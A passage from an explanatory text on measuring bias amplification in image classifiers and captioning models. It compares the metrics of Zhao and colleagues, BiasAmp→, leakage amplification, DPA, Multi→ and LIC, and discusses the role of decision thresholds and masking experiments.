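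Memorising does not explain all of Glickman and Sharot's results. A network that had memorised the random labels would probably have classified about 53% of new arrays as sad, but theirs classified all of them as sad. Their network, which was trained with dropout, must have been far from memorising those labels. How closely a network fits its training labels can therefore determine whether it reproduces or amplifies a bias.

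### What could explain the rest of the rise

The network may have been poor at extracting information from the faces. The 57.6% estimate assumes that it extracted everything the pictures reveal about people's answers. But after training on those answers, it classified only 66% of arrays correctly, compared with 96% after training on correct labels. If its mistakes were unrelated to people's mistakes, it would agree with their answers only about 55% of the time, or perhaps 57% if both made more mistakes on borderline arrays. For evidence this weak, the formula gives a "more sad" share of about 63% to 69%, which includes the observed 65%.

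The problem with this explanation is that the network reportedly agreed with the human labels 69% of the time, and in a test of 300 arrays that is too far above 57% for the difference to be chance. If the 69% comes from arrays the network had not seen, its evidence about people's answers was stronger than first assumed, and the formula would give only about 55%.

The bell curves may also describe people's answers poorly. People called about 40% of the happy arrays sad. Suppose they did so 51% of the time for half of those arrays and 29% of the time for the other half. The best prediction for every array in the first half would be "more sad", so an ideal network would call 50% of happy arrays sad. The actual network did so for 49%. A slight majority of "sad" answers on many happy arrays could therefore produce the whole effect. Collecting several people's answers to each array would show whether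 such majorities exist.

Giving too much weight to weak features could also explain the network's bias. The network had almost no bias after training on correct labels, but weak features might matter more when noisy labels make the strong ones less useful. This kind of bias would not necessarily match the skew in the labels, so reversing that skew might not reverse the bias.

Other details of training probably matter too. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that the strength of amplification correlated with a model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and with the amount of training data, and that it could vary greatly during training. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analysed simplified networks mathematically and found that there may be a best training time, or a best penalty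 on large weights, for avoiding amplification. However, it defines amplification differently, dividing the gap in error between two groups under a shared model by the gap when each group has its own model, and counting any result above 1 as amplification. Its theory therefore does not predict what share of faces a network will label sad.

### Separating bias from noise

The share of "more sad" answers depends on both how noisy a judge is and where the judge draws the line. Signal detection theory separates these two influences. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, it assumes that each case produces an impression and that the judge says yes when the impression is stronger than a criterion, much like a classifier's decision threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of case produce,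 in standard deviations. The measure c is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point between those averages, in the same units, and is negative when the judge leans towards yes.

Many common measures, including the percentage of correct answers, depend on both sensitivity and response bias. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of radiologists who classified the same X-rays differently, partly because their response biases differed.

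The same confusion can make a machine seem more biased than a person. Suppose both call an array sad when its average rank seems to be below 26.3, instead of the correct 25.5. The machine measures the average exactly, while the person's impression has random errors with a standard deviation of nearly 10 ranks. If the averages and the errors follow bell curves, the person will be right about 63% of the time and call 53% of arrays sad, like the participants. The machine will call about 58% sad, the share whose true average is below 26.3. Its output bias is more than twice as large as the person's, although both use the same criterion, because the person's errors put arrays on the wrong side of the criterion in both directions, which brings the share of "more sad" answers closer to one half.

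This 58% almost matches the 57.6% from Leino and colleagues' formula because the two calculations describe nearly the same situation. The best way to predict a noisy judge's answers is to apply that judge's criterion without the noise. A network that learned people's criterion perfectly and applied it consistently would therefore appear to amplify their bias, even though it had only removed their inconsistency.

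Removing noise does not always increase the bias. If no array had an average between 25.5 and 26.3, the machine would classify every array correctly and return exactly 50%. The effect depends on how many cases lie between the correct line and the judge's criterion, and many of the random arrays in this experiment fell there.

By the same measures, the network did more than remove noise. The error rates in the face experiment give a d′ of about 0.67 and a c of about −0.08 for people, and a d′ of 0.91 and a c of −0.44 for the network. So d′ grew by about a third, while c became more than five times as large. If the network had kept people's criterion and only had less noise, both would have grown in the same proportion. On the scale of ranks, people's criterion was about 0.8 above the correct line and the network's was about 3 above it. By this estimate, the network amplified the bias nearly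 fourfold, compared with fivefold by the raw share.

These figures rest on the assumptions that 50 people can be treated as a single judge and that impressions vary equally for happy and sad arrays. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers can test the second assumption with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. For a fairer comparison, researchers would therefore ask participants how confident they were, and would show them some arrays twice to measure their noise, as Murray and colleagues did with the spots. They would also have many people judge each array and take the majority answer, which averages out individual noise and is the human counterpart of a hard decision. If majorities called 58% of arrays sad, only the rise from 58% to 65% would need a further explanation.

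Researchers could report the average of the network's estimated probabilities as well as its final labels. If the average probability of "more sad" were 53%, the probabilities would have reproduced the participants' bias, and converting them to labels would have added the other 12 points.

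## Women, men and cooking: counting pairs of labels in image classifiers

In the face experiment, each array had one label, so the share of "more sad" answers was enough to measure bias. Ordinary photographs have several labels, and bias may appear in how often two of them occur together, such as a person's gender and activity. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues measured such biases by counting pairs of labels. Most later metrics build on theirs, although it has faults that change what their results mean.

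### Two collections of pictures

The first collection, imSitu, consists of photographs of activities. Each photograph's labels name the activity and who or what fills each of its roles. In a picture of cooking, for example, the agent is the person who cooks, and a spatula may fill another role. Zhao and colleagues kept 212 activities that people perform, which left about 60,000 pictures.

The second collection, COCO, shows everyday scenes and has labels for 80 types of object. These labels do not distinguish men from women, so the researchers took gender from the five captions that people had written for each picture. They labelled a picture "man" or "woman" if any caption mentioned one, and dropped pictures whose captions mentioned both. They also dropped objects that rarely appeared with people, which left 66. Both collections record gender as annotators perceived it, with only two values.

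The classifiers chose all the labels for a picture together, by scoring combinations such as "woman" with "cooking". This helps when part of a picture is unclear. If the scene looks like cooking, a blurred object in someone's hand is probably a spatula. But it also lets the classifier use cooking as evidence that the person is a woman.

### The bias score and mean amplification

For each activity or object, Zhao and colleagues calculated a bias score:

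b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

Here o is the activity or object, g is a gender, and c(o, g) is the number of pictures that have both labels. Men were the agents in 33% of the cooking pictures used for training, so b(cooking, man) is 0.33 and b(cooking, woman) is 0.67. In 47% of the activities, at least 70% of the agents were of one gender. In COCO, 87% of the objects appeared more often with men than with women.

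The researchers then compared the scores in the training labels, written b\*, with the scores in the classifier's predictions for new pictures, written b̃:

Mean amplification = (1 / |O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)]

The sum includes only pairs with b\* above one half, so each activity or object counts once, for the gender that appears with it more often in training. |O| is the number of activities or objects. A positive result means the majority gender's share grew on average.

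In the predictions, men were the agents in only 16% of cooking pictures. The women's share had risen from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 17 points. Zhao and colleagues also describe this as a disparity that grew from 33% to 68%. This disparity is the gap between the women's and men's shares, so it changes by twice as much as either share. The shift was larger for serving, where the men's share fell from 40% to 12%. For tuning, men were 88% of the agents in training and 100% in the predictions.

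Mean amplification was 0.050, or 5 points, for activities in imSitu. For objects in COCO, the paper's text gives 0.036, but its results table gives 0.032 for what appear to be the same pictures and 0.040 for a separate test set. Amplification was stronger where the input bias was already large. It averaged 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects that were paired with one gender at least 70% of the time. Only 46% of activities showed any amplification, so the imSitu average comes from large increases in some activities rather than a general rise.

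### Corpus-level constraints

Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the amplification without retraining the classifiers. For each activity or object, they required the share of men in the predictions to be within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data. They called these limits corpus-level constraints because they apply to the predictions for a whole set of pictures rather than to each one.

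To meet the constraints, a program first labels every picture as usual and calculates the shares. If cooking has too few men, the program slightly raises the score for "man" with "cooking" on every picture, then labels all the pictures again. The first labels to change are those where "man" and "woman" had almost equal scores. The program repeats this until all the constraints hold or it has completed 100 rounds. It doesn't use the correct labels for the new pictures, but it relies on those pictures having the same make-up as the training set.

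The table shows the results on the test sets. Performance means accuracy in naming activities and roles for imSitu, and average precision in detecting objects for COCO.

| | imSitu, before | imSitu, after | COCO, before | COCO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Constraints broken | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |
| Performance | 24.14% | 24.01% | 45.40% | 45.38% |

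Amplification fell by 40.5% in imSitu and 47.5% in COCO. Performance suffered almost no loss, probably because the method mostly changes labels the classifier was unsure about. However, nearly half of the 212 activities still broke their constraints afterwards, and the men's share of cooking rose only from 16% to 20%. The method also needs a large batch of pictures, because one picture isn't enough to calculate a share.

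### Where the count goes wrong

Four years later, Wang and Russakovsky examined this metric, which they call BiasAmp-MALS after the title *Men Also Like Shopping*. They call a group characteristic such as gender a protected attribute (A), and the label to predict, such as "cooking" or "oven", a task (T). They identified three faults in the metric and illustrated the first two with small invented datasets. The versions here use painting as the task.

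One fault of the metric is that it counts only positive correlations, meaning pairs in which a group has more than its equal share of a task. Suppose 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are painting, and two models each make ten mistakes that strengthen the link between women and painting. The first model labels the ten painting men as not painting, so women make up all 40 predicted painters, up from 40 of the 50 actual painters, and the metric gives 0.20. The second labels the ten women who are not painting as painting, so women make up 50 of the 60 predicted painters, and the metric gives only 0.033.

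With three groups, the metric can miss the amplification completely:

| Group | People | Actually painting | Predicted to be painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Only group 1 has more than a third of the painters, and its share is 40 out of 70 both in reality and in the predictions, so the metric gives zero. Yet the model predicts that nobody in the group that painted least was painting, and that everyone in group 3 was, although only two-thirds of them were.

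Unequal group sizes also make the metric misleading. Suppose 30 of 90 people in one group are painting, compared with 20 of 30 in another. The larger group supplies 60% of the painters, so the metric links painting with that group, even though its members are half as likely to paint. A model that labels everyone in the smaller group as painting, and nobody in the larger one, exaggerates the real difference as much as possible. Yet its score is −0.6, which looks like a strong dampening of bias.

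In COCO, men appeared in 56% of the training pictures with ovens, so BiasAmp-MALS counted ovens as associated with men. But COCO has about two and a half times as many pictures of men as of women, which puts men's share of those pictures at roughly 71%. Compared with that, 56% is low, so ovens are associated with women. In the classifier's predictions, men's share of oven pictures was 10 points lower than in training. The classifier had amplified the association with women, but BiasAmp-MALS counted the change as a reduction in bias.

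The remaining fault is that the metric does not distinguish between predicting the object from the person and predicting the person's gender from the object. Zhao and colleagues had listed keyboards among the objects whose association with men grew by more than 10 points, and the men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky compared the same predictions with the correct labels. In pictures of men, the classifier detected keyboards in 0.20% of pictures, although they occurred in 0.32%. In pictures with keyboards, it labelled 78% of the people as men, when 70% were. The excess therefore came from predicting gender, and a better keyboard detector would not have removed it.

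The choice of remedy depends on the direction of the amplification. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, extend this distinction to image captions. If a captioning model tends to add a knife when the image shows a woman, they recommend training it on more pictures of women with other objects. If it tends to write "woman" when the image shows a knife, they recommend more pictures of men with knives.

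Reducing a model's bias in guessing gender can also increase its bias in describing the rest of the scene. Wang and Russakovsky examined Equalizer, a captioning model designed to get gendered words right. In several pictures, it replaced a wrong "man" with a correct "woman" but made new mistakes about the rest of the scene that reflected the person's gender. They suggest that captions could often use "person" instead, which would remove the bias in guessing gender altogether.

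### Directional amplification

Wang and Russakovsky's own metric, BiasAmp→, measures the two directions separately. A→T is amplification in which the protected attribute skews the predicted task, and T→A is amplification in which the task skews the predicted attribute. Both use the same formula:

BiasAmp→ = (1 / (|A| × |T|)) × Σ [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)]

The sum covers every pair of a group a and a task t. The other terms are:

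- |A| is the number of groups and |T| is the number of tasks, so the result is an average over all pairs.
- y is 1 if P(a and t) is greater than P(a) × P(t), meaning that the group and the task occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Otherwise y is 0. In practice, the training labels determine y.
- Δ is the change from the correct labels to the predictions. For A→T, it is P(t̂ | a) − P(t | a), the share of group a that the model labels with task t minus the share that really has it. For T→A, it is P(â | t) − P(a | t), the share of pictures with task t that the model assigns to group a minus the share that really shows that group.

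When y is 1, an increase counts as amplification. When y is 0, the minus sign makes a decrease count as amplification instead.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, and 75% of the women and 25% of the men are painting. A model labels 90% of the women and 10% of the men as painting. For women, y is 1 and Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, which contributes 0.15. For men, y is 0 and Δ is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, which also contributes 0.15 once the sign is reversed. A→T amplification is the average of the two contributions, (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15.

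The formula also corrects the results for the invented cases. A→T is 0.18 for the three groups in the table, 0.33 for the two groups of unequal size, and 0.10 for both models that made ten mistakes. T→A is zero in every case because those models always identified the group correctly.

More familiar measures of fairness do not show whether a classifier amplifies an association. If a classifier is always right about men but sometimes wrong about women, the gap in accuracy is the same whether it labels ten percentage points too many women as painting or ten too few, even though only the first error amplifies the association between women and painting.

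One drawback of BiasAmp→ is that it requires the correct labels for the test pictures, whereas the older metric needs only the predictions and the training labels. Its average can also hide opposite effects for different objects. In Wang and Russakovsky's results for COCO, average T→A amplification was about 3 points, but individual objects ranged from −13 points for trucks to +27 for baseball gloves.

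A low score is not always good either. A model that labelled 25% of the women and 75% of the men in the example as painting would score −0.5, although it had merely reversed the association. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for fairness, warns that minimising the score directly would produce models like this. The toolkit minimises the score's absolute value instead.

Finally, Wang and Russakovsky point out that the sizes of A→T and T→A are not comparable. For example, the classifier missed more than a third of the keyboards in pictures of men, but because keyboards are so rare, this changed the A→T share by only 0.12 points. The error in guessing gender changed the T→A share by 8 points.

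### Hiding the people in the pictures

To test whether the metrics distinguish the two directions of bias amplification, Wang and Russakovsky trained classifiers on three versions of COCO: the original images, images with a noisy mask over each person, and images with each person completely covered. Hiding the person should reduce gender's influence on which objects the classifier predicts, so A→T should fall. The classifier must also rely more on objects to predict gender, so T→A should rise. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

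| Metric | Original | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasAmp-MALS | 0.010 ± 0.004 | 0.014 ± 0.008 | 0.019 ± 0.006 |
| A→T | 0.001 ± 0.002 | −0.004 ± 0.001 | −0.005 ± 0.002 |
| T→A | 0.027 ± 0.013 | 0.043 ± 0.009 | 0.049 ± 0.009 |

The directional metric changed as expected, but the older one nearly doubled, which could lead a developer to conclude that hiding people makes a classifier more biased in general. The A→T row shows that masking reduced the bias relevant to a developer who wants to detect objects and doesn't need to predict gender.

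Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that results overlap between the two kinds of mask, so the evidence is clearer for the contrast between the original pictures and full masks than for the steps between. A→T was indistinguishable from zero at the start, so masking moved the classifier from roughly reproducing the association to slightly dampening it, rather than removing an existing amplification. T→A increased on average, but the size of the change varied widely between objects. For cats it rose from about 2 points to 20, while for dining tables it hardly changed.

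Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, repeated the test with a newer type of network and added an independent check, an estimate of how much of each gender prediction came from parts of the picture outside the person. That share rose from 38% with the original pictures to 52% when a box covered the whole person. Over the same four stages of masking, T→A rose steadily from −0.023 to 0.060. BiasAmp-MALS went from 0.0001 to 0.0004, then to −0.0016 and finally 0.015, with no consistent trend.

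Support for the A→T measure is weaker. Tokas and colleagues ranked nine classifiers by their A→T amplification on imSitu, and compared this ranking with one based on a separate estimate of how strongly gender influenced the classifiers' predictions of activities. The two rankings agreed loosely, with a correlation of about 0.4. But eight of the nine A→T scores were between −0.0014 and −0.0017, so small random differences could have determined their order. Both counting metrics also give zero whenever the training labels are balanced, even if the pictures contain other clues to gender. Researchers have developed different metrics for that case.

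### A learned bias or a decision threshold?

Wang and Russakovsky also found a much simpler way to reduce the amplification that Zhao and colleagues had measured in COCO. The original classifier labelled the person as a man in 75.6% of pictures, but men appeared in only 71.2%. Without retraining the classifier, they used a separate set of pictures to adjust its decision threshold for gender so that the predicted share of men matched the actual share. This reduced BiasAmp-MALS on the test set from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the corpus-level constraints had reduced it only to 0.021.

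A rough calculation shows why one threshold had such a large effect. Suppose the 4.4 points of extra men were spread evenly over all the objects. This would add 4.4 points of amplification for the 87% of objects with a male majority in training and subtract 4.4 points for the other 13%. The average would be about 0.032, most of the 0.040 that the researchers measured. The classifier's tendency to predict "man" too often for all objects may therefore account for most of the original figure, and its exaggeration of which objects go with which gender for only a small part.

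The same calculation suggests why the constraints achieved less. They allowed each object's share of men to differ from its training value by up to 5 points, so an excess of 4.4 points for every object would violate none of them.

This result undermines the COCO figure as evidence of a learned stereotype, but classifiers trained on COCO may still have learned one. BiasAmp-MALS merges directions and mismeasures amplification for objects such as ovens, so effects that cancel out may produce a value near zero. In the masking experiment, Wang and Russakovsky set their thresholds to match the expected shares, yet T→A amplification on the original pictures was still 0.027, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. They used a different classifier, but their result shows that matching the overall share of men does not always remove the amplification.

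A more direct test is to measure bias in the probabilities before any rule turns them into labels. The face experiment lacks this comparison, but Jia, Meng and colleagues made it for imSitu in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020). For each activity, they added up the probabilities the classifier gave to men and to women, instead of counting only its top choices. These totals give the shares that sampling would produce on average. Mean amplification was 0.032 in the probabilities and 0.097 in the top choices. The second figure is about twice what Zhao and colleagues reported for the same collection, so it is safer to compare the two figures with each other than with the earlier study.

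By this measure, about a third of the amplification was already in the probabilities, and hard decisions added the rest. Jia and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities until their average amplification was slightly below zero (−0.005). Accuracy barely changed, and amplification in the top choices fell to 0.067, close to the 0.065 that hard decisions had seemed to add.

The coin example illustrates the part added by hard decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a hiring example in which this effect widens a gap between women and men from 2 points to 100.

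The amplification in the probabilities is harder to explain. A classifier whose probabilities matched the training shares would show none. Jia and colleagues observed that the probabilities became more extreme as the network began to overfit, or fit peculiarities of its training pictures that did not carry over to new ones. They suspect that overfitting is a major cause, but did not test this by varying overfitting independently. That explanation would be consistent with Hall and colleagues' later finding that amplification correlates with overconfidence.

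So the amplification in imSitu came from both sources, while much of the figure for COCO depended on a threshold. The source makes no difference to someone who sees only the labels, but for a developer it determines how to fix the problem. Adjusting a threshold takes minutes and needs no new training, whereas skewed probabilities may require different data or a different training method.

A threshold that corrects the total can still leave individual groups wrong. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, a classifier with thresholds matched to the annotators' rates came within 1% of the correct total number of labels for news articles and manifestos in nine languages. But its totals for individual languages were off by 16.5% on average, and differences between languages shrank by about 40%. Similarly, a classifier for COCO could label the right number of people as men overall,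 but too many of those with keyboards and too few of those with ovens. Breaking down the recalibrated predictions by object would show how much of the drop to 0.001 comes from errors that cancel out.

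## Measuring bias that label counts miss

A classifier can learn a bias from pictures whose labels are balanced. Tokas and colleagues imagine a version of imSitu in which half of the cooking pictures show women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men do not. The dataset has no label for hairnets, so counting the labels "woman" and "cooking" reveals no association, but the classifier can still use the hairnets as evidence of gender.

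Suppose a test set has 100 women and 100 men, and half of each group are cooking. A classifier that uses hairnets as a sign of cooking misses some men who cook without one and wrongly labels some women who wear one on a factory line as cooking. In total, it labels 65 of the women and 35 of the men as cooking. Both counting metrics are zero, as they are whenever the labels are balanced. In BiasAmp→, the 15-point rise for women and the 15-point fall for men cancel out.

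### Guessing gender from the labels

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, replaced counting with prediction. Their method, often called leakage amplification, uses an attacker model, which learns to guess a person's gender from a picture's labels without seeing the picture. The attacker works with equal numbers of women and men, so if the labels contain no information about gender, it is right only half the time. The method has four steps:

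1. Train an attacker on the true labels and record how often it guesses correctly for new pictures. This is the dataset leakage.
2. Flip true labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions, and measure the leakage again.
3. Train another attacker on the classifier's outputs. Its success rate is the model leakage.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

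Step 2 is necessary because random errors weaken the link between labels and gender. Without this step, a classifier could appear to reduce a bias just by making many mistakes.

In the hairnet example, an attacker can guess gender correctly from the true labels for only 50% of people, with or without random flips. From the predictions, the attacker can guess "woman" for everyone predicted to be cooking and "man" for everyone else. These guesses are correct for 65 women and 65 men, or 65% of people, so the amplification is 15 points.

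Wang and colleagues applied the method to classifiers that predicted objects in COCO or activities in imSitu but did not predict gender. They then removed pictures until each label occurred about equally often with women and men, and trained new classifiers on the remaining pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses about gender.

| Training data | From true labels | From labels with random errors | From classifier's outputs | Amplification (points) |
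|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but amplification stayed almost the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. For example, children might appear in many cooking pictures, and they might appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection. A classifier that associates children with cooking would then label too many women as cooking.

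Without the correction for accuracy, amplification in COCO would be 2.7 points for the original data and 10.1 for the balanced data. The finding that balancing made no difference to amplification therefore depends on random flips being a fair model of unbiased error. Balancing also reduced the COCO classifier's model leakage by 7 points. This may be partly because the classifier trained on balanced data had only about a quarter as many training pictures and was less accurate.

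The two attackers also received different information. The one for true labels was given only whether each object was present, while the one for the classifier was given a numerical score for every object. A score for "handbag" that was too low to produce a label might still help predict gender. Some of the measured amplification may come from this extra detail, and giving both attackers yes-or-no labels would show how much.

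A remedy can reduce bias amplification as measured by label counts without reducing leakage amplification. The corpus-level constraints that had roughly halved BiasAmp-MALS in COCO slightly raised leakage amplification, from 12.85 points to 13.15. Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict gender from the classifier's internal features, while the classifier is trained to make this difficult and still recognise objects. This reduced leakage amplification in COCO from 9.93 points to 4.57. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds, fell only from 53.75 to 52.54. Covering each person with a box reduced leakage amplification almost as much, to 5.29, but lowered the F1 score to 41.81.

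*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) still uses this method and averages five runs, because each set of random flips gives a slightly different result. The result also depends on the attacker. When Wang and colleagues tried seven attackers with different designs and amounts of training data, their estimates of model leakage in COCO ranged from 68.5% to 71.0%. They treat each leakage estimate as a lower bound, since a better attacker might find more information. The amplification estimate is not a lower bound, because it would shrink if a better attacker raised the leakage estimate more for the true labels than for the model's outputs.

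### Combinations of labels

Sometimes a bias shows up only when labels are counted in combination. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) found in *Men Also Do Laundry* that imSitu's pictures of people unloading things show mostly men, as do its indoor pictures. But its pictures of people unloading things indoors show mostly women, often with laundry or dishes.

Their metric, Multi→, extends BiasAmp→ to combinations of labels. It measures the change for each combination in the same two directions, then averages the sizes of the changes without their signs, so opposite changes don't cancel out. When the researchers balanced imSitu label by label, average T→A amplification for single labels was 0.7 points when signs were kept and 11.9 when they were ignored.

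Because Multi→ ignores signs, it gives the same score to a classifier that weakens every association as to one that strengthens them all by the same amount. In a test by Tokas and colleagues on the COMPAS data, BiasAmp→ was −0.038 and Multi→ was +0.038. Random variation also adds to the score instead of averaging out, especially for rare combinations, where a few pictures can change a group's share by tens of percentage points. Even a fairly accurate classifier may therefore score well above zero. Multi→ also uses only the existing labels, so it could measure a change in "cooking" caused by the hairnets but not identify them as the cause.

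### Predicting in two directions

The attackers in leakage amplification always guess gender from task labels, so the result does not show whether gender skewed the task or the task skewed gender. Wang and Russakovsky also point out that it relies on many labels at once, which makes a bias harder to trace. Tokas and colleagues kept the attackers but used a separate pair for each direction. They call their metric Directional Predictability Amplification, or DPA. For A→T, it works as follows:

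1. Flip true task labels at random until they are as accurate as the classifier's predictions. If the classifier is right 70% of the time, flip 30% of the labels.
2. Train an attacker to guess these task labels from each person's true gender. Its performance is the dataset bias, D.
3. Train another attacker to guess the classifier's task predictions from true gender. Its performance is the model bias, M.
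4. Calculate DPA = (M − D) / (M + D).

For T→A, both attackers start from the true task. One predicts the labelled gender, after random flips, and the other predicts the classifier's output for gender. The two attackers in each pair receive the same input, so any difference between them comes from their targets. Tokas and colleagues repeat the random flips and report a confidence interval.

DPA ranges from −1 to 1, with positive values for amplification and negative ones for dampening. Unlike leakage amplification, it measures the change relative to the bias already present. If bias rises from 0 to 0.05, DPA is 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, the maximum. If it rises from 0.90 to 0.95, DPA is 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03. Tokas and colleagues give about 0.06 for the second case, which is the increase divided by the original bias alone. They argue that introducing bias into unbiased data is more worrying than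 adding the same amount to heavily biased data.

That judgement is defensible, but the formula takes it to an extreme. A rise from zero to 0.001 gets the same maximum score as a rise from zero to 0.95, so a trivial or accidental bias would look as serious as a huge one. Equal increases may also deserve equal weight if the harm depends on how many people receive a wrong label. Reporting D and M alongside DPA would let readers judge how much an increase matters.

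In practice, D is rarely zero, because even an uninformed attacker gets some answers right. If performance is measured as accuracy and the two possible answers are equally common, the lowest sensible value of D is 0.5. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 then gives a DPA of only 0.05.

In their experiments, Tokas and colleagues scored attackers with a different measure, the inverse of cross-entropy. Cross-entropy penalizes an attacker for giving the right answer a low probability, so its inverse is large when the attacker is confident and correct. With this measure, the same gain in accuracy raises DPA more when accuracy is already high, the reverse of their example. If an attacker's stated confidence always matches its accuracy, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% gives a DPA of about 0.004, while a rise from 90% to 95% gives about 0.24. Whether DPA overstates small biases therefore depends on how researchers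 score the attackers, and in these experiments it probably understated them.

DPA can also count a common outcome as bias. In a hiring example from the same paper, 200 men and 100 women apply, and the employer hires 50 men and 25 women. Both groups are hired at a rate of 25%, so BiasAmp→ measures no bias in the data. But an attacker that always guesses "rejected" is right 75% of the time without using gender, and DPA counts this accuracy as dataset bias. Tokas and colleagues recommend BiasAmp→ for such cases. DPA also gives only one overall figure for each direction, which can hide opposite changes for different tasks.

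### Hiding people again, with balanced labels

The earlier masking test used pictures with unbalanced labels, so BiasAmp→ could detect the growing T→A bias. Tokas and colleagues also ran the test on 6,156 COCO pictures in which 12 kinds of object each appeared equally often with women and men. The table compares the two versions. The rows for outside evidence give estimates of how much of the classifier's gender prediction came from parts of the picture outside the person.

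| Labels | Measure | Original | Partial mask | Full outline mask | Box mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Outside evidence | 38% | 43% | 45% | 52% |
| Unbalanced | DPA, T→A | −0.015 | 0.137 | 0.602 | 0.809 |
| Unbalanced | Multi→, T→A | 0.151 | 0.118 | 0.361 | 0.561 |
| Unbalanced | Leakage amplification | 0.037 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.027 |
| Balanced | Outside evidence | 46% | 47% | 48% | 49% |
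| Balanced | DPA, T→A | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| Balanced | Multi→, T→A | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Balanced | Leakage amplification | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With balanced labels, BiasAmp→ was zero at every stage, although the classifier relied slightly more on the background at each stage. In one picture, the classifier relied increasingly on skis and ski poles, which were not among the 12 labelled objects. DPA rose at every stage in both versions.

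Masking people in images is not a fair test of leakage amplification, which measures how much a model's object predictions reveal about gender. Masking mainly affects how the model predicts gender from objects, so there is little reason to expect leakage to rise.

The size of DPA is also hard to interpret. The first network had a DPA of 0.809 with 52% outside evidence. When Tokas and colleagues repeated the test with VGG16, an older type of network, outside evidence reached 80% for the unbalanced pictures, but DPA reached only 0.024. DPA followed the change within each network, but it did not show which network relied more on the background.

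In another test, the researchers planted a hidden clue that had the same role as the hairnets. Using balanced pictures with and without sinks, they set one pixel to a fixed value, more often in pictures of men with sinks and women without sinks. As they strengthened this pattern in four steps, DPA rose from 0.083 to 0.138, while BiasAmp→ and leakage amplification stayed at zero. Tokas and colleagues write that only DPA increased, but in their results Multi→ also rose steadily, from 0.257 to 0.302.

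### Bias in captions

Free text is harder to count than labels. A word count treats "cooking" and "making dinner" as different tasks, though they mean much the same, and it counts "cooking" in both "a man is cooking" and "a man is not cooking". *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) therefore adapts leakage to whole sentences, in a metric called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning).

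LIC first replaces words such as "woman" and "his" with a neutral marker. An attacker model then predicts the person's gender from the rest of the caption. A correct prediction is scored by the attacker's confidence in it, and a wrong prediction is scored zero. An attacker with no useful information would be right half the time with 50% confidence, for an average of 25 out of 100. LIC is the average score for the captioning model's output minus the average for human captions of the same pictures. Because people use a wider vocabulary than the captioning model, Hirota and colleagues also replace any word in the human captions that the model never uses.

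All nine captioning models tested had positive LIC scores, from 3.7 to 11.8. Equalizer scored highest. Its focus on gendered words reduced errors in those words from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised its LIC from 7.2 to 11.8, which fits the new mistakes that Wang and Russakovsky had noticed in its captions.

LIC's scores depend on the encoder, the part of the attacker that converts a caption into numbers. With a simple encoder trained from scratch, the model NIC scored 3.7, which means amplification. With BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, NIC scored −0.8, which would mean slight dampening, but a score this close to zero is well within the variation between runs. Hirota and colleagues call LIC robust because NIC had the lowest score and Equalizer the highest with every encoder. *RELIC*, a reproduction by van Raaphorst, Gonzalez and colleagues, found the same trends, but its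 additional experiments, which included age bias, did not always show them.

The ranking may be fairly stable, but the measured amount of amplification depends on the encoder. When BERT replaced the simple encoder, all nine scores fell, by almost 5 points on average. BERT raised the average for human captions by about 8 points but the average for generated captions by only about 3.5, probably because human captions contain subtler clues to gender that the simple encoder missed. Some of the apparent amplification may therefore arise because generated captions are plainer and their clues are easier to find.

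*ImageCaptioner2* (Bakr, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different weakness by using a captioning model as the attacker and giving it the picture, with the person covered, as well as the masked caption. In a test on pictures where people's gender was unclear, the metric's scores correlated at 0.80 with human judgements of how often captions revealed a gender, compared with 0.54 for LIC. Nair and colleagues object that a masked picture may still contain clues to gender, so the result mixes bias in the picture with bias in the caption.

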